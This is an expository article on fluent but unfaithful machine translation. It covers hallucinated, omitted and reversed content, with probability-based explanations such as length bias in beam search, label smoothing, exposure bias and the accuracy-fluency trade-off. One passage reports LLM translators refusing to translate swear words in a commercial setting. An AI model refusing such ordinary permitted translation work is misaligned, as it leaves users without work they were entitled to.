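# Fluent but unfaithful machine translation: invented, omitted and reversed content

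## How neural translation works and three ways it loses the meaning

Machine translation is the use of software to translate text from one human language into another. The original text is called the source, and the translation is called the target. Neural networks, which learn to translate from large collections of text, have dominated the field since about 2016. For widely used languages, their output often reads as smoothly as a professional translator's.

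Fluency is how natural and grammatical a translation reads, and a reader can judge it without seeing the source. Adequacy, often called accuracy or faithfulness, is how completely and correctly the translation carries the source's meaning, so judging it requires both texts. Schemes for marking translation errors keep the two apart. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), for example, separates semantic errors such as mistranslation and omission from non-semantic ones such as faulty grammar and awkward collocations. A translation can have either quality without the other. A fluent one can still add content (hallucination), drop it (omission) or state the opposite (reversal).

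### One word at a time

A dedicated translation model is a neural network trained only to translate, usually on millions of sentence pairs in two languages. It typically has an encoder, which turns the source text into arrays of numbers, and a decoder, which uses those numbers to write the translation one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the decoder assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the source and the tokens already written. The software picks a token, adds it to the translation and repeats the step until it picks a special token that marks the end of the sentence.

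The chain rule of probability connects these steps to the sentence as a whole. Write x for the source and y₁, y₂, …, yₙ for the words of the target. Then:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The probability of the target is the product of each word's probability given the source and the earlier target words. If a model gave the words of a three-word target probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the target's probability would be 0.36. Researchers often take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, 2022) divides that sum by the number of words and treats the result as the model's confidence in its translation.

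Decoding is the procedure that picks one translation from the possible ones, which are far too numerous to score individually. The simplest version takes the most probable word at each step. Beam search carries several partial translations forward and returns the highest-scoring complete one it finds.

Each factor in the formula depends on both the source and the preceding target words. A word can be probable because it translates something in the source or because it follows naturally from those preceding words, and the probability alone is not enough to tell which.

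An LLM translator is a general large language model that translates when a user instructs it to. It is trained mostly to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text of all kinds, and then trained further to follow instructions. It usually has no separate encoder. The instruction, the source and the target so far form one continuous text, which the model extends. The chain rule still holds, but x now includes the instruction as well as the source.

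*Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes LLM translation as an instruction-following task. Such translation can fail in ways that have little to do with the source text. In *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, Vasileva and Sim (2026) tested detection methods at a commercial translation company. They found LLM output that opened with phrases such as "Certainly!", comments on the model's word choices, and refusals to translate swear words.

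### Hallucination

A hallucination is content in a translation that has no basis in the source, whether one added phrase or an entire unrelated sentence. Some of the clearest examples come from Guerreiro and colleagues, who trained a dedicated German–English model and had professional translators classify its most suspicious outputs.

An oscillatory hallucination repeats a word or phrase. For example, the model translated a German sentence saying that people speak of "aporia" when the underlying rules make a compromise impossible as "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia." A detached hallucination is fluent but largely or wholly unrelated to the source. The model translated a German line inviting guests to move into their rooms, open the windows and marvel at the view as "The staff were very friendly and helpful." Detachment can also be partial. The model kept only the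 city from a complaint that bus and underground tickets cost too much, especially in Stockholm, and wrote that a hotel stands "in the centre of Stockholm, close to the train station".

LLM translators make a similar range of errors when translating from languages with very little training text. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) examined English translations from languages such as Dinka and Kanuri. Some were irrelevant or random, some matched the source sentence only in topic, and some translated the sentence but added invented material.

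Subtle inventions add a few plausible words to an otherwise sound translation. Vasileva and Sim call these additions "minimally detached". In their example, an English sentence warns that the acceleration of "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" is a grave threat to world peace. The Dutch target attributes the programme to North Korea ("van Noord-Korea"), although the English sentence names no country. In a more everyday example from Wu and colleagues, a speaker mentions having got a television box for upstairs, and the Chinese target adds that the speaker bought it on Tmall, a Chinese shopping site. Both additions fit their sentences well, but they are factual claims that the original writer did not make.

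A hallucination differs from an ordinary mistranslation, although the line is hard to draw. In *HalOmi*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) had annotators ask three questions about a wrong word in the translation: whether some source word belongs to the same general category of meaning, whether the two have any semantic connection, and whether there is a reasonable theory of how one led to the other. The word counts as hallucinated only if every answer is no. *LQM* (2026), a scheme for classifying translation errors, gives an Arabic example. The source concerns a sister's long delay or arrears, but the English translation was "Now, your sister is very spoiled", and nothing in the Arabic corresponds to "spoiled".

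### Omission

An omission is source content that is missing from the target. Vamvas and Sennrich (2022), in *As Little as Possible, as Much as Necessary*, illustrate it with the English sentence "But they haven't played against a team like us" and the German target "Aber sie haben nicht gespielt", which means "But they haven't played." They constructed the pair by deleting "against a team like us" from the English before translating it, so the omission is not an error that a system made on the full sentence. This short omission turns a remark about the quality of earlier opponents into a claim that the team has not played at all.

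Dale and colleagues collected omissions that a dedicated translation model covering some 200 languages made without such help. In one example, the English source says that after the war Germans "aren't trusted to have many" submarines. The Arabic translation omits "trusted to" and says instead that Germans cannot obtain many of these things.

The same collection contains a far worse case, a sports report in which a player has two goals and two assists in Washington's 5–3 win over the Atlanta Thrashers. In the Chinese translation, he once won two awards at a match in Atlanta but did not receive any award. The goals, the assists, the score and Washington are all missing, and the last clause is a hallucination. Omission and hallucination often occur together, since a model that loses part of the source may still produce a sentence of normal length.

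Annotators following the guidelines in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) mark an addition only in the target text and an omission only in the source. An omission leaves no wrong word in the target to mark.

### Reversal

A reversal is a translation that states the opposite of the source, often because a negation has been lost. *It's not a Non-Issue* (Hossain, Anastasopoulos and colleagues, 2020) gives examples from the 2018 and 2019 rounds of WMT, an annual competition between translation systems. One Turkish sentence advises people who cannot take criticism from voters not to run for public office. The best Turkish–English system of 2018 translated it as saying that if you can't take the criticism, "you're a candidate for state duty". In a Lithuanian court report, the family of a dead motorcyclist wants an acquittal overturned, but in the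 English translation the family's lawyer asks "for the conviction to be lifted".

These are old systems. On the sentences in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026), recent LLMs preserved negation almost perfectly in most of the languages tested. But a translation can keep the "not" and still reverse the meaning if it replaces the negated word with its opposite. *Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) discusses the Chinese phrase *bu xi*, "not spare", as in sparing no expense. One system dropped the negation and wrote "spend", which keeps the sense. In another example, the translation kept the negation but changed "spare" to "spend", which reversed the meaning. Comparing the number of negative words in the source and the translation would have flagged the first translation, which was acceptable, and missed the error in the second.

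A translation can also swap who does what to whom. Metzger, Phophichit and Dhammahaso (2026), in *From Outliers to Errors*, had four LLMs translate scripture from Pali, the language of the Theravada Buddhist canon. In one verse, the daughters of Māra, the Buddha's tempter, promise their downcast father that they will snare and bind the man who troubles him and bring the man under Māra's power. In one model's translation, the daughters tell Māra "we will bind you" and "you will be under our control", which makes him the victim of the plot rather than its beneficiary. The English is grammatical, and the verse still makes a kind of sense.

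### Changes that are not errors

Good translators often add and remove words. One legitimate kind of addition, called explicitation, spells out what the source implies. In *PETra*, Osmelak, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) collected examples from translated talks and parliamentary debates. If the source has only the name "Angela Merkel", a translator can write "Angela Merkel, former German Chancellor" for readers who may not know her. A translator can also convert a mile to 1.6 kilometres. Translation scholars have described explicitation since the 1950s, and Blum-Kulka proposed in 1986 that translations are generally more explicit than untranslated texts.

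LLM translators do this too. Vasileva and Sim found an Italian translation that expanded "NSW" in "NSW government architect" to "New South Wales". Few Italians would recognise the abbreviation, and the expansion doesn't change the meaning. In another translation, the British "A&E" became *pronto soccorso*, the ordinary Italian term for an emergency department. Vasileva and Sim also accept "il negozio di Al" (Al's shop) as a correct expansion of "Al's" in "Al's was around the corner". It is correct only if Al's is a shop and not a bar or his home, and a reader would have to check the surrounding text to know.

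The "North Korea" example also depends on context. Osmelak and colleagues count replacing a pronoun with the person it refers to as explicitation. If an earlier sentence of the English text had named North Korea, translating "its" as "North Korea's" would have been the same kind of clarification. Based on the sentence alone, it is a guess. Whether added words clarify or guess depends on whether the source, read in context, supports them. The number of added words is a poor guide, since both "New South Wales" and "North Korea's" look like small expansions.

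Translators also condense. "In the next few days" can become "in den nächsten Tagen" in German, literally "in the next days", and the rater who examined this example for Vamvas and Sennrich judged that "few" needed no translation. Just as an acronym may be expanded, "Federal Bureau of Investigation" may become "FBI" for readers who know it better that way. The word "not" can disappear without changing the meaning, as when "not clear" becomes "unclear". *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* instructs its annotators that not every omission or expansion is an error, because a good translation often calls for "not maximum but optimal accuracy".

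Careful raters disagree about some of these cases. A Chinese sentence reported that about fifty applications had "at present" come in from Russian agricultural firms, and the English translation left out "at present". Vamvas and Sennrich's rater called that a real omission, but three earlier raters had marked no accuracy error in the same translation. Metzger and colleagues call an error major if it would materially mislead someone relying only on the translation, for example about who did what or whether something was affirmed or denied. By that standard, leaving out "at present" is a minor error, while the error about binding Māra is major.

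### What writers mean by "hallucination"

Translation researchers disagree about what counts as a hallucination. Guerreiro and colleagues exclude omissions, which some earlier researchers had included. They also exclude wrong names and dates, because they consider a wrong name a failed attempt to translate something, not a departure from the source. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) defines a hallucination more broadly, as output that the source does not logically support. Its categories include changed names, dates, negations and antonyms, so a reversed meaning counts as a hallucination.

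Researchers have stretched the term "hallucination" further for LLM translators. Wu and colleagues base their benchmark on a wider definition that covers any output that breaks the constraints of the instruction or the source, including untranslated text and text in the wrong language. *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) adds refusals. Vasileva and Sim also class refusals as detached outputs, but they prefer the word "confabulation" for invented content.

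The number of hallucinations researchers count depends on how they define the term. If a user asks for Japanese and the model answers in Chinese, Wu and colleagues count a hallucination. Dale and colleagues' annotators would have marked the same output as incomprehensible, and the researchers would have discarded it. A hallucination rate therefore means little without its definition, and two published rates may not measure the same failure.

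### Why the target alone is not enough

The wide definitions include some failures that readers can spot without checking the source. Someone who knows only the target language will notice a refusal, an answer in the wrong language or a word repeated fifty times. Dale and colleagues set garbled text apart for this reason. It is plainly bad whatever the source was, so it misleads nobody, whereas hallucinations and omissions are mostly fluent and show up as errors only against the source. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* goes further on omissions, stating that readers can see that a passage remains untranslated but have "no chance" of noticing information that is missing.

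Both arguments rest on the nature of the errors, not on experiments with readers, and "no chance" is too strong for some cases. The Chinese sports sentence contradicts itself because the player both wins two awards and receives none. A hotel that appears in the middle of a complaint about ticket prices would puzzle an attentive reader. Readers can notice these errors because the invented content fits its context badly, but a small addition that fits is much harder to notice. The Dutch sentence about North Korea is grammatical, on topic and believable, and a Dutch reader could not tell from it that the English named no country.

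## Theory: why training for likely text can produce unfaithful text

A translation can be fluent, believable and wrong about the source, as the Dutch sentence about North Korea was. One explanation is that neural models learn to write likely text, which is not always faithful. This explanation is partly right, but one difficulty is that developers train translation models to write text that is likely given a particular source, and a faithful translation fits that description very well.

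### Two ways for a sentence to be probable

Bayes' rule, an identity of probability theory, separates how likely a text is from how well it explains the source. With x for the source and y for the target, as before:

P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y) / P(x)

P(y) is the probability of y as a piece of target-language text, regardless of the source. P(x | y) is the probability of the source x if y is its translation, and it is low if y omits or changes the source's content. P(x) is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect their ranking. *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation* (Lim, Vylomova and colleagues, 2024) uses P(y) as a measure of fluency and P(x | y) as a measure of accuracy.

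An example with invented numbers shows how an unfaithful translation can be the most probable one. A model translated the German line about opening the windows and marvelling at the view as "The staff were very friendly and helpful." Suppose that, as English text, this stock sentence is 1,000 times as probable as the faithful translation. If the German is a million times as probable given the faithful translation as given the stock sentence, the faithful translation is favoured by 1,000 to 1. But if the model has learned so little about these German words that this ratio is only 100, the stock sentence is favoured by 10 to 1. In the extreme case, the German is equally probable given every candidate, so P(y | x) equals P(y) and the most probable translation is the most probable English text.

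The same split applies to each word. Write h for the target words so far and w for the next one:

P(w | x, h) = P(w | h) × P(x | h, w) / P(x | h)

The first factor is how often w follows those words in the target language. The rest is how much w improves the explanation of the source. After "close to the train", a model can safely guess "station" from English alone. But only the source can determine some words, such as a name or a number. If the source is unfamiliar, or the model makes little use of it, the model will choose the usual continuation for these words too, which may be wrong.

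Bayes' rule holds for any set of probabilities, so it does not show how a model computes them. The statistical systems of the 1990s estimated P(y) and P(x | y) separately and multiplied them, but neural models generally do not. Eikema and Aziz (2020) point out in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* that these models have no explicit probability for a target sentence on its own, because the network computes P(y | x) directly. An ordinary neural translation model therefore has no separate fluency score that could outweigh an accuracy score. The formula describes what happens if the model gets too little from the source, but it does not explain why that would happen.

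### The objection: training rewards use of the source

During training, the model receives a source sentence and a human translation of it, called the reference. The model assigns each reference word a probability conditional on the source. The loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, measured in nats if the logarithms are natural. Training adjusts the model to lower this loss.

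Suppose a model's loss on a 20-word sentence is 10 nats when it uses the source and 60 nats when it predicts from the target words alone. A model that ignored the source would have 50 nats of extra loss on that sentence, and a similar amount on millions of others. In general, the average loss without the source cannot fall below H(Y), the entropy (roughly, the unpredictability) of the target text. Using the source lowers this limit to H(Y | X), the unpredictability that remains once the source is known. The difference between the two limits is the mutual information between the source and target texts, which is very large for translations.

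A model achieves the lowest possible average loss when its probabilities match what human translators write. In clean training data, translators almost never turn a complaint about ticket prices into a hotel description, so this ideal model would almost never do so either. The objective does not reward fluency at the expense of the source. Fluent but unfaithful text therefore needs another cause, such as scarce or faulty training data, a decoding procedure that picks an unrepresentative output, or a difference between training and use.

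Eikema and Aziz provide some evidence for this view. They trained models to translate between English and three other languages (German, Nepali and Sinhala), then sampled translations by picking each word at random in proportion to its probability. The samples were fairly close to human translations not used in training in their length, vocabulary and word order. Beam search produced translations that differed more from the human ones and were usually shorter.

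Authentic English sentences picked at random would pass the same tests without translating anything, so this support is weaker than it may seem. A comparison with reference translations is more informative. On METEOR, an automatic score for similarity to a reference, the average sample scored between 0 and 14.4 points below the beam search output, depending on the language pair and type of text. The samples clearly carried information from their sources, but in some settings they were much worse translations than the beam search output.

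The objection also applies only to the best possible model on sources like those in the training data. The loss doesn't directly constrain what a real model does with sources unlike those in its training data, and a fallback on common target-language phrases is most plausible for such sources.

The argument also fits dedicated translation models better than LLM translators. For most of its training, an LLM predicts the next word of a text without a source or reference translation. This still rewards using the preceding text, which includes the source when a user asks for a translation. But the argument that 50 nats per sentence are at stake applies directly only to training text that contains translations.

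### Reversal: a small word in a large sum

Using the source greatly reduces the loss on a sentence as a whole, but the reduction can be small for the one word that decides the meaning. Suppose the reference for the same 20-word sentence, with a total loss of 10 nats, contains "not". The word contributes 0.05 nats (−ln 0.95) if the model gives it a probability of 0.95, and 0.36 nats if the probability drops to 0.70. That drop raises the loss by 0.31 nats, about 3% of the total, but it raises the probability of writing something other than "not" from 5% to 30%.

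The loss also rises by 0.31 nats when the model makes a harmless shift between synonyms, such as when the reference has "large" and its probability drops from 0.475 to 0.35 because the model gives more to "big". The increase depends only on the ratio between the old and new probabilities. *Semantic Label Smoothing for Sequence to Sequence Problems* (2020) notes that changing even a few words can change the meaning of a factual sentence, but the standard loss has no term for how much the meaning changes.

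Training does not reward reversals. If the model gave "not" a probability of 0.01, that word alone would add 4.6 nats to the loss, almost half the earlier total for the whole sentence. Training therefore strongly discourages confident reversals but only weakly discourages moderate doubt. If one sentence in ten contains a negation, lowering the probability of "not" from 0.95 to 0.70 raises the average loss over all sentences by only about 0.3%, which a developer who watches the average could miss.

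The calculation does not show how often models get negation wrong. With enough data, even a weak training signal can teach a model to translate negation correctly, and the near-perfect negation scores of recent LLMs in most of the languages tested suggest that it often does.

### Omission: why short outputs gain

Omission is more directly linked to probability. A translation's probability is the product of its words' probabilities, each below 1, so every extra word lowers it. If each of ten words has a probability of 0.8, the translation's probability is about 0.107.

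Now suppose that after the fifth word the model gives the stop token a probability of 0.35 and the correct sixth word 0.65. The other nine words still have a probability of 0.8 each, and the stop after the tenth word is certain. The full translation has a probability of 0.8⁹ × 0.65, or 0.087. The translation that stops halfway has a probability of 0.8⁵ × 0.35, or 0.115. The half translation is more probable than the full one, even though the model gave the correct next word the highest probability at every step.

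The output depends on the decoding method. A program that always takes the most probable next word continues after the fifth word and produces the full translation. Beam search may also keep the short version and select it because its overall probability is higher. A more thorough search can therefore give a worse translation.

Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, demonstrated this with a Russian–English model. With 10 candidates in the beam, the translations were 90% as long as the reference and scored 24.9 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference that runs from 0 to 100. With 1,000 candidates, they were 31% as long and scored 3.7, and 37.3% of them were empty. Murray and Chiang explain that a full translation beats an empty one only if the product of all its word probabilities is higher than the probability of stopping immediately. To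 rule out the empty output, the model therefore has to estimate that product before it has written a word.

The usual repair is length normalisation, which divides the log-probability by the number of tokens. With the stop token included, the full translation in the example scores −2.44 / 11 = −0.22 and the short one −2.17 / 6 = −0.36, so the full translation now has the higher score and ranks first. Another repair adds a fixed reward for each word. In the example, 0.06 per word would be enough. For Russian–English, Murray and Chiang's tuning procedure found rewards between 0.56 and 0.72, which raised the wide beam's score from 3.7 to 25.7 BLEU.

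### When the most probable translation is empty

Beam search examines only a tiny fraction of the possible translations, so it cannot establish which one is most probable under the model. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, used an exact search to find it. Because each added word can only lower a translation's probability, their program could discard a partial translation as soon as it became less probable than the most probable complete one found so far, without risk of missing the best.

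An exact search for the most probable translation, run on a dedicated English–German model and 2,169 news sentences, returned an empty translation for 51.8% of the sentences. Beam search with 10 candidates never returned an empty translation and scored 30.3 BLEU, whereas exact search scored 2.1. Beam search worked only because it missed the most probable output for 57.7% of the sentences. A larger and more refined model did better, but its most probable output was still empty for 25.8%. For almost all sentences of more than 40 tokens, the most probable translation was empty.

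The same bias that favours empty translations also favours partial ones, which can deceive a reader. When Stahlberg and Byrne excluded outputs shorter than a quarter of the source, many of the most probable translations were still only 30% to 50% of the source length. Length normalisation restored normal lengths. In a test on about half of the sentences, it raised the score for exact search from 27.2 to 36.4 BLEU, though ordinary beam search without it scored 37.0.

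When the researchers fixed the output length to that of the reference, exact search scored 37.9, better than beam search. No real system has the reference length, but the result shows that the model ranked translations of the right length sensibly. The model mostly went wrong in comparing short outputs with long ones, and the experiment gives little reason to think that it rated fluent inventions above faithful sentences.

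Eikema and Aziz instead take the empty translations as evidence that the single most probable output, called the mode, is a poor summary of what a model has learned. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, yet almost no real sequence looks like that. A translation model similarly spreads its probability over a huge number of sentences. Eikema and Aziz drew 1,000 sample translations of each source sentence. Depending on the model and test data, between 3% and 33% of source sentences had at least one empty translation among their samples, and those sentences had 1.2 on average.

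They recommend a decoding method called minimum Bayes risk, which compares samples with one another and returns the one most similar to the rest on average. An empty output resembles none of the others, so the method does not choose it. With 30 samples, the method scored slightly higher than beam search on average over six translation directions, although beam search scored higher on German and English news.

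This argument is a good response to the criticism that models favour empty translations, but it addresses invented content less fully. If most samples contain the same invention, comparing them will not remove it. Many systems also still use beam search, which looks for high-probability outputs, so odd translations that the model ranks as highly probable matter in practice.

These experiments used models from 2018 to 2020. Two later works treat the issue as current. *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) describes beam search as common practice and cites recent evidence in its favour for LLM translation. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) lists length bias and the harm from wide beams among decoding challenges. However, both cite studies from 2017 to 2019 for the harm.

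Length bias also appears in quality estimation software, which scores a translation without a reference. *Penalizing Length* (2025) found that such scores increasingly underrate translations as they get longer. A system that used these scores to choose among candidates of different lengths could favour the shorter ones even if its translation model had no such bias.

### Second causes of short and empty outputs

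Training data normally contain no empty translations, yet models give them noticeable probability. In *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020) traced this to two details of how developers build and train the models.

The first is label smoothing, a common technique that trains a model to leave a little probability for wrong words so that it doesn't become overconfident. In their German–English model, it lowered the average log-probability of a reference word from −0.40 to −0.51. For a 20-word reference, the total falls from −8.0 to −10.2. The log-probability of the empty translation fell less, from −8.94 to −9.41, so smoothing makes it more likely than the reference. The effect on the model's output was modest. With a very wide beam, 52.5% of 200 test translations were empty with smoothing and 43.0% without.

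The stop token matters more, because the same token ends sentences of every length. A model that learns to stop after 8, 15 or 30 words also gives some probability to stopping after none. When Shi and colleagues gave each sentence length its own stop token, the share of empty German–English translations fell from 52.5% to 2.5%. They also tried removing English–German sentence pairs with unusual length combinations from the data, and under the strictest filter the share of empty translations fell from 42.5% to 1.0%.

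These results support the objection. The models were trained on conditional probability throughout, yet most of the empty outputs disappeared after changes to the stop token or the data.

A little noise in the training data can also make a bad output more probable than any good one, as Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) discuss in *MAP's not dead yet*. Suppose that a simple sentence has 20 equally good translations, and that a fault sometimes replaces the translation with one of ten bad outputs. Each good translation stays more probable than each bad output as long as the fault affects fewer than a third of the examples. But a task such as writing the abstract of a scientific paper might have 2¹⁰⁰ good answers. Each is then so improbable that a fault in one example in a trillion is enough to make a bad output the most probable. Even a model that had learned the data perfectly would reproduce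 this ranking, although its samples would almost never include the bad output.

This explains why, in their measurements of a Chinese–English model, the empty translation was more often the most probable output for longer sources, even though its probability fell as the source got longer. Longer sentences have many more acceptable translations, so the probability of each one falls even faster. When Yoshida and colleagues searched for the most probable translation of a given length, up to 12 tokens, they nearly always found fluent text related to the source, provided the length allowed a full sentence.

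They also tested LLaMA-7B, an early open LLM, on general instructions rather than translation. Its most probable answer was empty for 70.7% of prompts. Further training on following instructions reduced that rate to 16% in one version and 7.7% in another.

By the same arithmetic, noisy training data could produce detached hallucinations as well as empty outputs. If faulty data pair one fluent stock sentence with many unrelated sources, the model may give that sentence more probability than any single good translation of a long source, because the good translations divide their probability among thousands of wordings. The experiments with deliberately damaged data test whether noise has this effect.

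### Keeping a record of what has been translated

Before neural networks, phrase-based systems translated by looking up short phrases and assembling the results, and they kept a record of which source words they had translated. *Modeling Coverage for Neural Machine Translation* (Tu, Lu and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a four-word source sentence, whose record starts as {0, 0, 0, 0}. If the system translates the second and third words as a phrase, the record becomes {0, 1, 1, 0}. The system may not translate any word twice, and it finishes only when the record is {1, 1, 1, 1}. A word could still be translated badly, but the system could not skip it. A neural decoder has no such record and stops when it picks the stop token.

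Tu and colleagues added a softer version to a neural model with attention, a mechanism that weights each source word at every step by how much it should influence the next target word. In its simplest form, their coverage record is the running total of each source word's weights. A refined version divides each total by the number of target words the source word is likely to need. The Chinese word *bèipò*, for example, needs three English words, "were forced to". The record feeds back into the attention mechanism, which can learn to shift weight towards words that have received little so far.

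Two evaluators checked translations of 200 Chinese sentences. The original model left 25.0% of source words untranslated, and the best coverage version left 16.7%. The share of words translated more than once fell from 4.5% to 2.7%. *Modeling Past and Future for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) later reported a smaller benefit. Its evaluators found 8.8% of source words untranslated in a stronger baseline and 7.7% with coverage.

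An example from Tu and colleagues shows the limits of their coverage model. A Chinese sports report ends by saying that the team had four wins and eight losses while a player was recovering from surgery. The original model dropped this clause. The coverage model translated it as "with a team in the period of 4 to 8", which covers the source words but does not convey the team's record.

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a method that leaves the model alone and changes how beam search ranks its candidates:

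score = log P(y | x) / lp + cp

lp = (5 + |y|)^α / (5 + 1)^α

cp = β × Σᵢ log(min(aᵢ, 1))

Here |y| is the length of the translation, and aᵢ is the total attention that source word i has received. The term lp is a gentler form of length normalisation, and cp is a coverage penalty. A source word adds nothing to the penalty if its total attention is 1 or more, and adds more as the total approaches zero. The developers usually set both α and β to 0.2.

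The ten-word example shows why both terms are useful. Assume the source also has ten words, and each receives a total attention of at least 1 in the full translation. The short translation takes six steps, including the stop token. Five source words receive a total of 1 each, and the other five share the remaining attention equally, at 0.2 each.

| Ranking rule (higher wins) | Full translation | Stops after five words |
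|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | −2.44 | −2.17 |
| Log-probability per token | −0.22 | −0.36 |
| Google's length term only | −2.00 | −1.92 |
| Google's length and coverage terms | −2.00 | −3.53 |

With the length term alone, the short translation still scores higher, but adding the coverage penalty of 1.61 reverses the ranking. On English–French development data, the two terms together raised the score from 30.3 to 31.4 BLEU.

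They made much less difference after the developers trained the model further with reinforcement learning, which scored the model's own complete translations. The developers attribute this to the training already penalising missing and repeated content. If so, changing the training goal can partly replace a coverage record.

Coverage methods target omission and repetition. They offer little protection against reversal, since a model can give full attention to a negated verb and still write its opposite. They also rely on attention to track what the model has translated, though Tu and colleagues themselves warn that it is an imperfect guide. The encoder mixes information from neighbouring words, so attention to one position does not correspond exactly to one word.

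### Training on correct beginnings

During standard training, the model predicts each word of the reference translation given the correct words before it. In use, it predicts each word given its own earlier output, which may contain mistakes. This mismatch is called exposure bias.

The complaint about ticket prices in Stockholm may have become a hotel description because the model wrote "hotel" early on by mistake. The model then had a source about tickets and a partial translation about a hotel, a combination it would hardly ever have seen when training on clean data. After "The hotel is", "close to the train station" is a natural continuation. Each further word about the hotel makes the next one more likely, so a single error can grow into a detached hallucination.

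The proposed link with fluency is that the model can learn to rely too heavily on the earlier target words because they are always correct during training. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) describes this over-reliance as a hypothesis and tests it by estimating source contribution, the share of a prediction that comes from the source. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, conclude that exposure bias contributes to hallucinations on unfamiliar kinds of text.

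Exposure bias answers the objection in a way that noisy data cannot, because the mismatch exists even when the training data is perfectly clean and the loss is fully conditional on the source. But it affects the output only after the model makes a first mistake. Eikema and Aziz add that the decoding method may make the mismatch worse, because the statistics of beam search output differ from those of the training data much more than those of samples from a well-fitted model would.

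### Does accuracy cost naturalness?

The causes described so far are faults that better data, training or decoding might remove. Some researchers argue that systems also face an unavoidable trade-off between accuracy and fluency.

Lim and colleagues begin with Bayes' rule, by which P(y | x) is proportional to P(x | y) × P(y). Among the good translations of one sentence, P(y | x) is roughly constant, so if one factor is higher, the other must be lower. Their example is three German translations of "I issued you a refund of the book." The version with *gab* ("gave") is rated highest for fluency and lowest for accuracy, and the reverse is true of the version with *stellte … aus* ("issued", in a tense typical of formal writing). All six ratings lie between 23 and 25 on a scale of 0 to 25.

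The probability argument is close to a truism, because when two numbers have a fixed product, one must fall as the other rises. Human ratings are better evidence, since accuracy and fluency ratings don't have to move in opposite directions. Lim and colleagues used ratings of translations produced by learners and by competing machine translation systems. For most source sentences in both collections, the more accurate translations tended to be less fluent.

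Across all the machine translations, the correlation was positive, at 0.39. Some sentences are easy and get translations that are good in both respects, while others are hard and get poor ones. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. But the Bayesian account only partly predicted the human results. The sentences with the strongest trade-off in the model's probabilities were not the ones with the strongest trade-off in the ratings.

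In *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*, Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025) give a more general proof about whole systems instead of single sentences. They define a system's accuracy as the average score of its translations on some measure that compares them with the source, a reference or both. They define its naturalness by comparing all of its output with a large body of text originally written in the target language. A system is perfectly natural if no statistical test could distinguish its output from that text. Under this definition, a program that ignored its input and printed random sentences from German newspapers would be a perfectly natural translator into German.

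Let A(N) be the highest accuracy that any system can reach while keeping its naturalness at N or above. Flamich and colleagues prove that A(N) never rises as N increases, because a stricter requirement leaves fewer systems to choose from. They also prove that A(N) is concave if the measure of distance between the two bodies of text is convex. In that case, each equal gain in naturalness lowers the highest possible accuracy by at least as much as the previous one.

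A line that never rises could still be flat, in which case making translations more natural would not make them less accurate. To show that there is a real trade-off, the researchers must also assume that the standard for natural German does not depend on which language the text was translated from. The output of a perfectly accurate system depends on the source texts, so it would match that standard only by coincidence.

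A second theorem uses human translations as the standard instead. It shows that if some sources have more than one possible translation, no accuracy measure can have a best-scoring system whose output always matches the human translations, both for the given texts and for every slightly different mix of texts.

Their example is "Meine Lehrerin ist nett". "My teacher is nice" is natural English but loses the information that the teacher is a woman, while "My female teacher is nice" keeps it but sounds odd. The researchers also had an LLM, Gemini 1.5 Flash, produce 1,024 German candidates for each English sentence in a 2024 test set. They then selected candidates with varying weight on accuracy and naturalness, and as one improved, the other declined. Among the systems in the 2024 WMT competition, human ratings of accuracy and naturalness rose together for the weaker systems but moved in opposite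 directions for the best ones. The pattern was clearest for English–German and Japanese–Chinese.

The theorems do not show that training for likely text makes a system's translations more natural but less accurate. One system in the competition had the opposite pattern, with strong accuracy ratings and weaker fluency. Its developers had clearly tuned it to an automatic accuracy measure.

The trade-off also applies to systems that are already close to the best possible balance. It can explain why a good translator leaves out that a teacher is a woman, or chooses "gave" over "issued", but not the hotel in Stockholm or the reference to North Korea. Dutch has an ordinary word for "its", and using that word would have made the sentence more accurate and no less natural.

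## Experiments that change the input, the training data or the training goal

In theory, unfaithful output may have several causes, including unfamiliar sources, faulty training pairs and a training method that shows the model only correct beginnings of translations. Researchers can test a cause by changing it, keeping the rest of the system fixed, and measuring how the translations change. Most such experiments date from 2017 to 2021 and used dedicated translation models that are small and weak by present standards. Two from 2025 used LLM translators.

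### One added word

The smallest intervention is to add one word to the source. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018, usually cited in later work as Lee et al.) introduced a test of this kind. The software translates a sentence and keeps the sentence if its translation scores above 0.09 against the reference on an adjusted form of BLEU that runs from 0 to 1. It then inserts a token into the source and translates again. If the new translation scores below 0.01 against the old one, meaning they share almost no wording, it counts as a hallucination. The first threshold is lenient, so some of the original translations may already have been poor.

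Many variants of the neural architecture then in use failed this test. Agarwal and colleagues tried different remedies and found that training on additional, altered data significantly reduced hallucinations. They also found signs of instability in the decoder, but their attempts to use this finding to reduce hallucinations were inconclusive.

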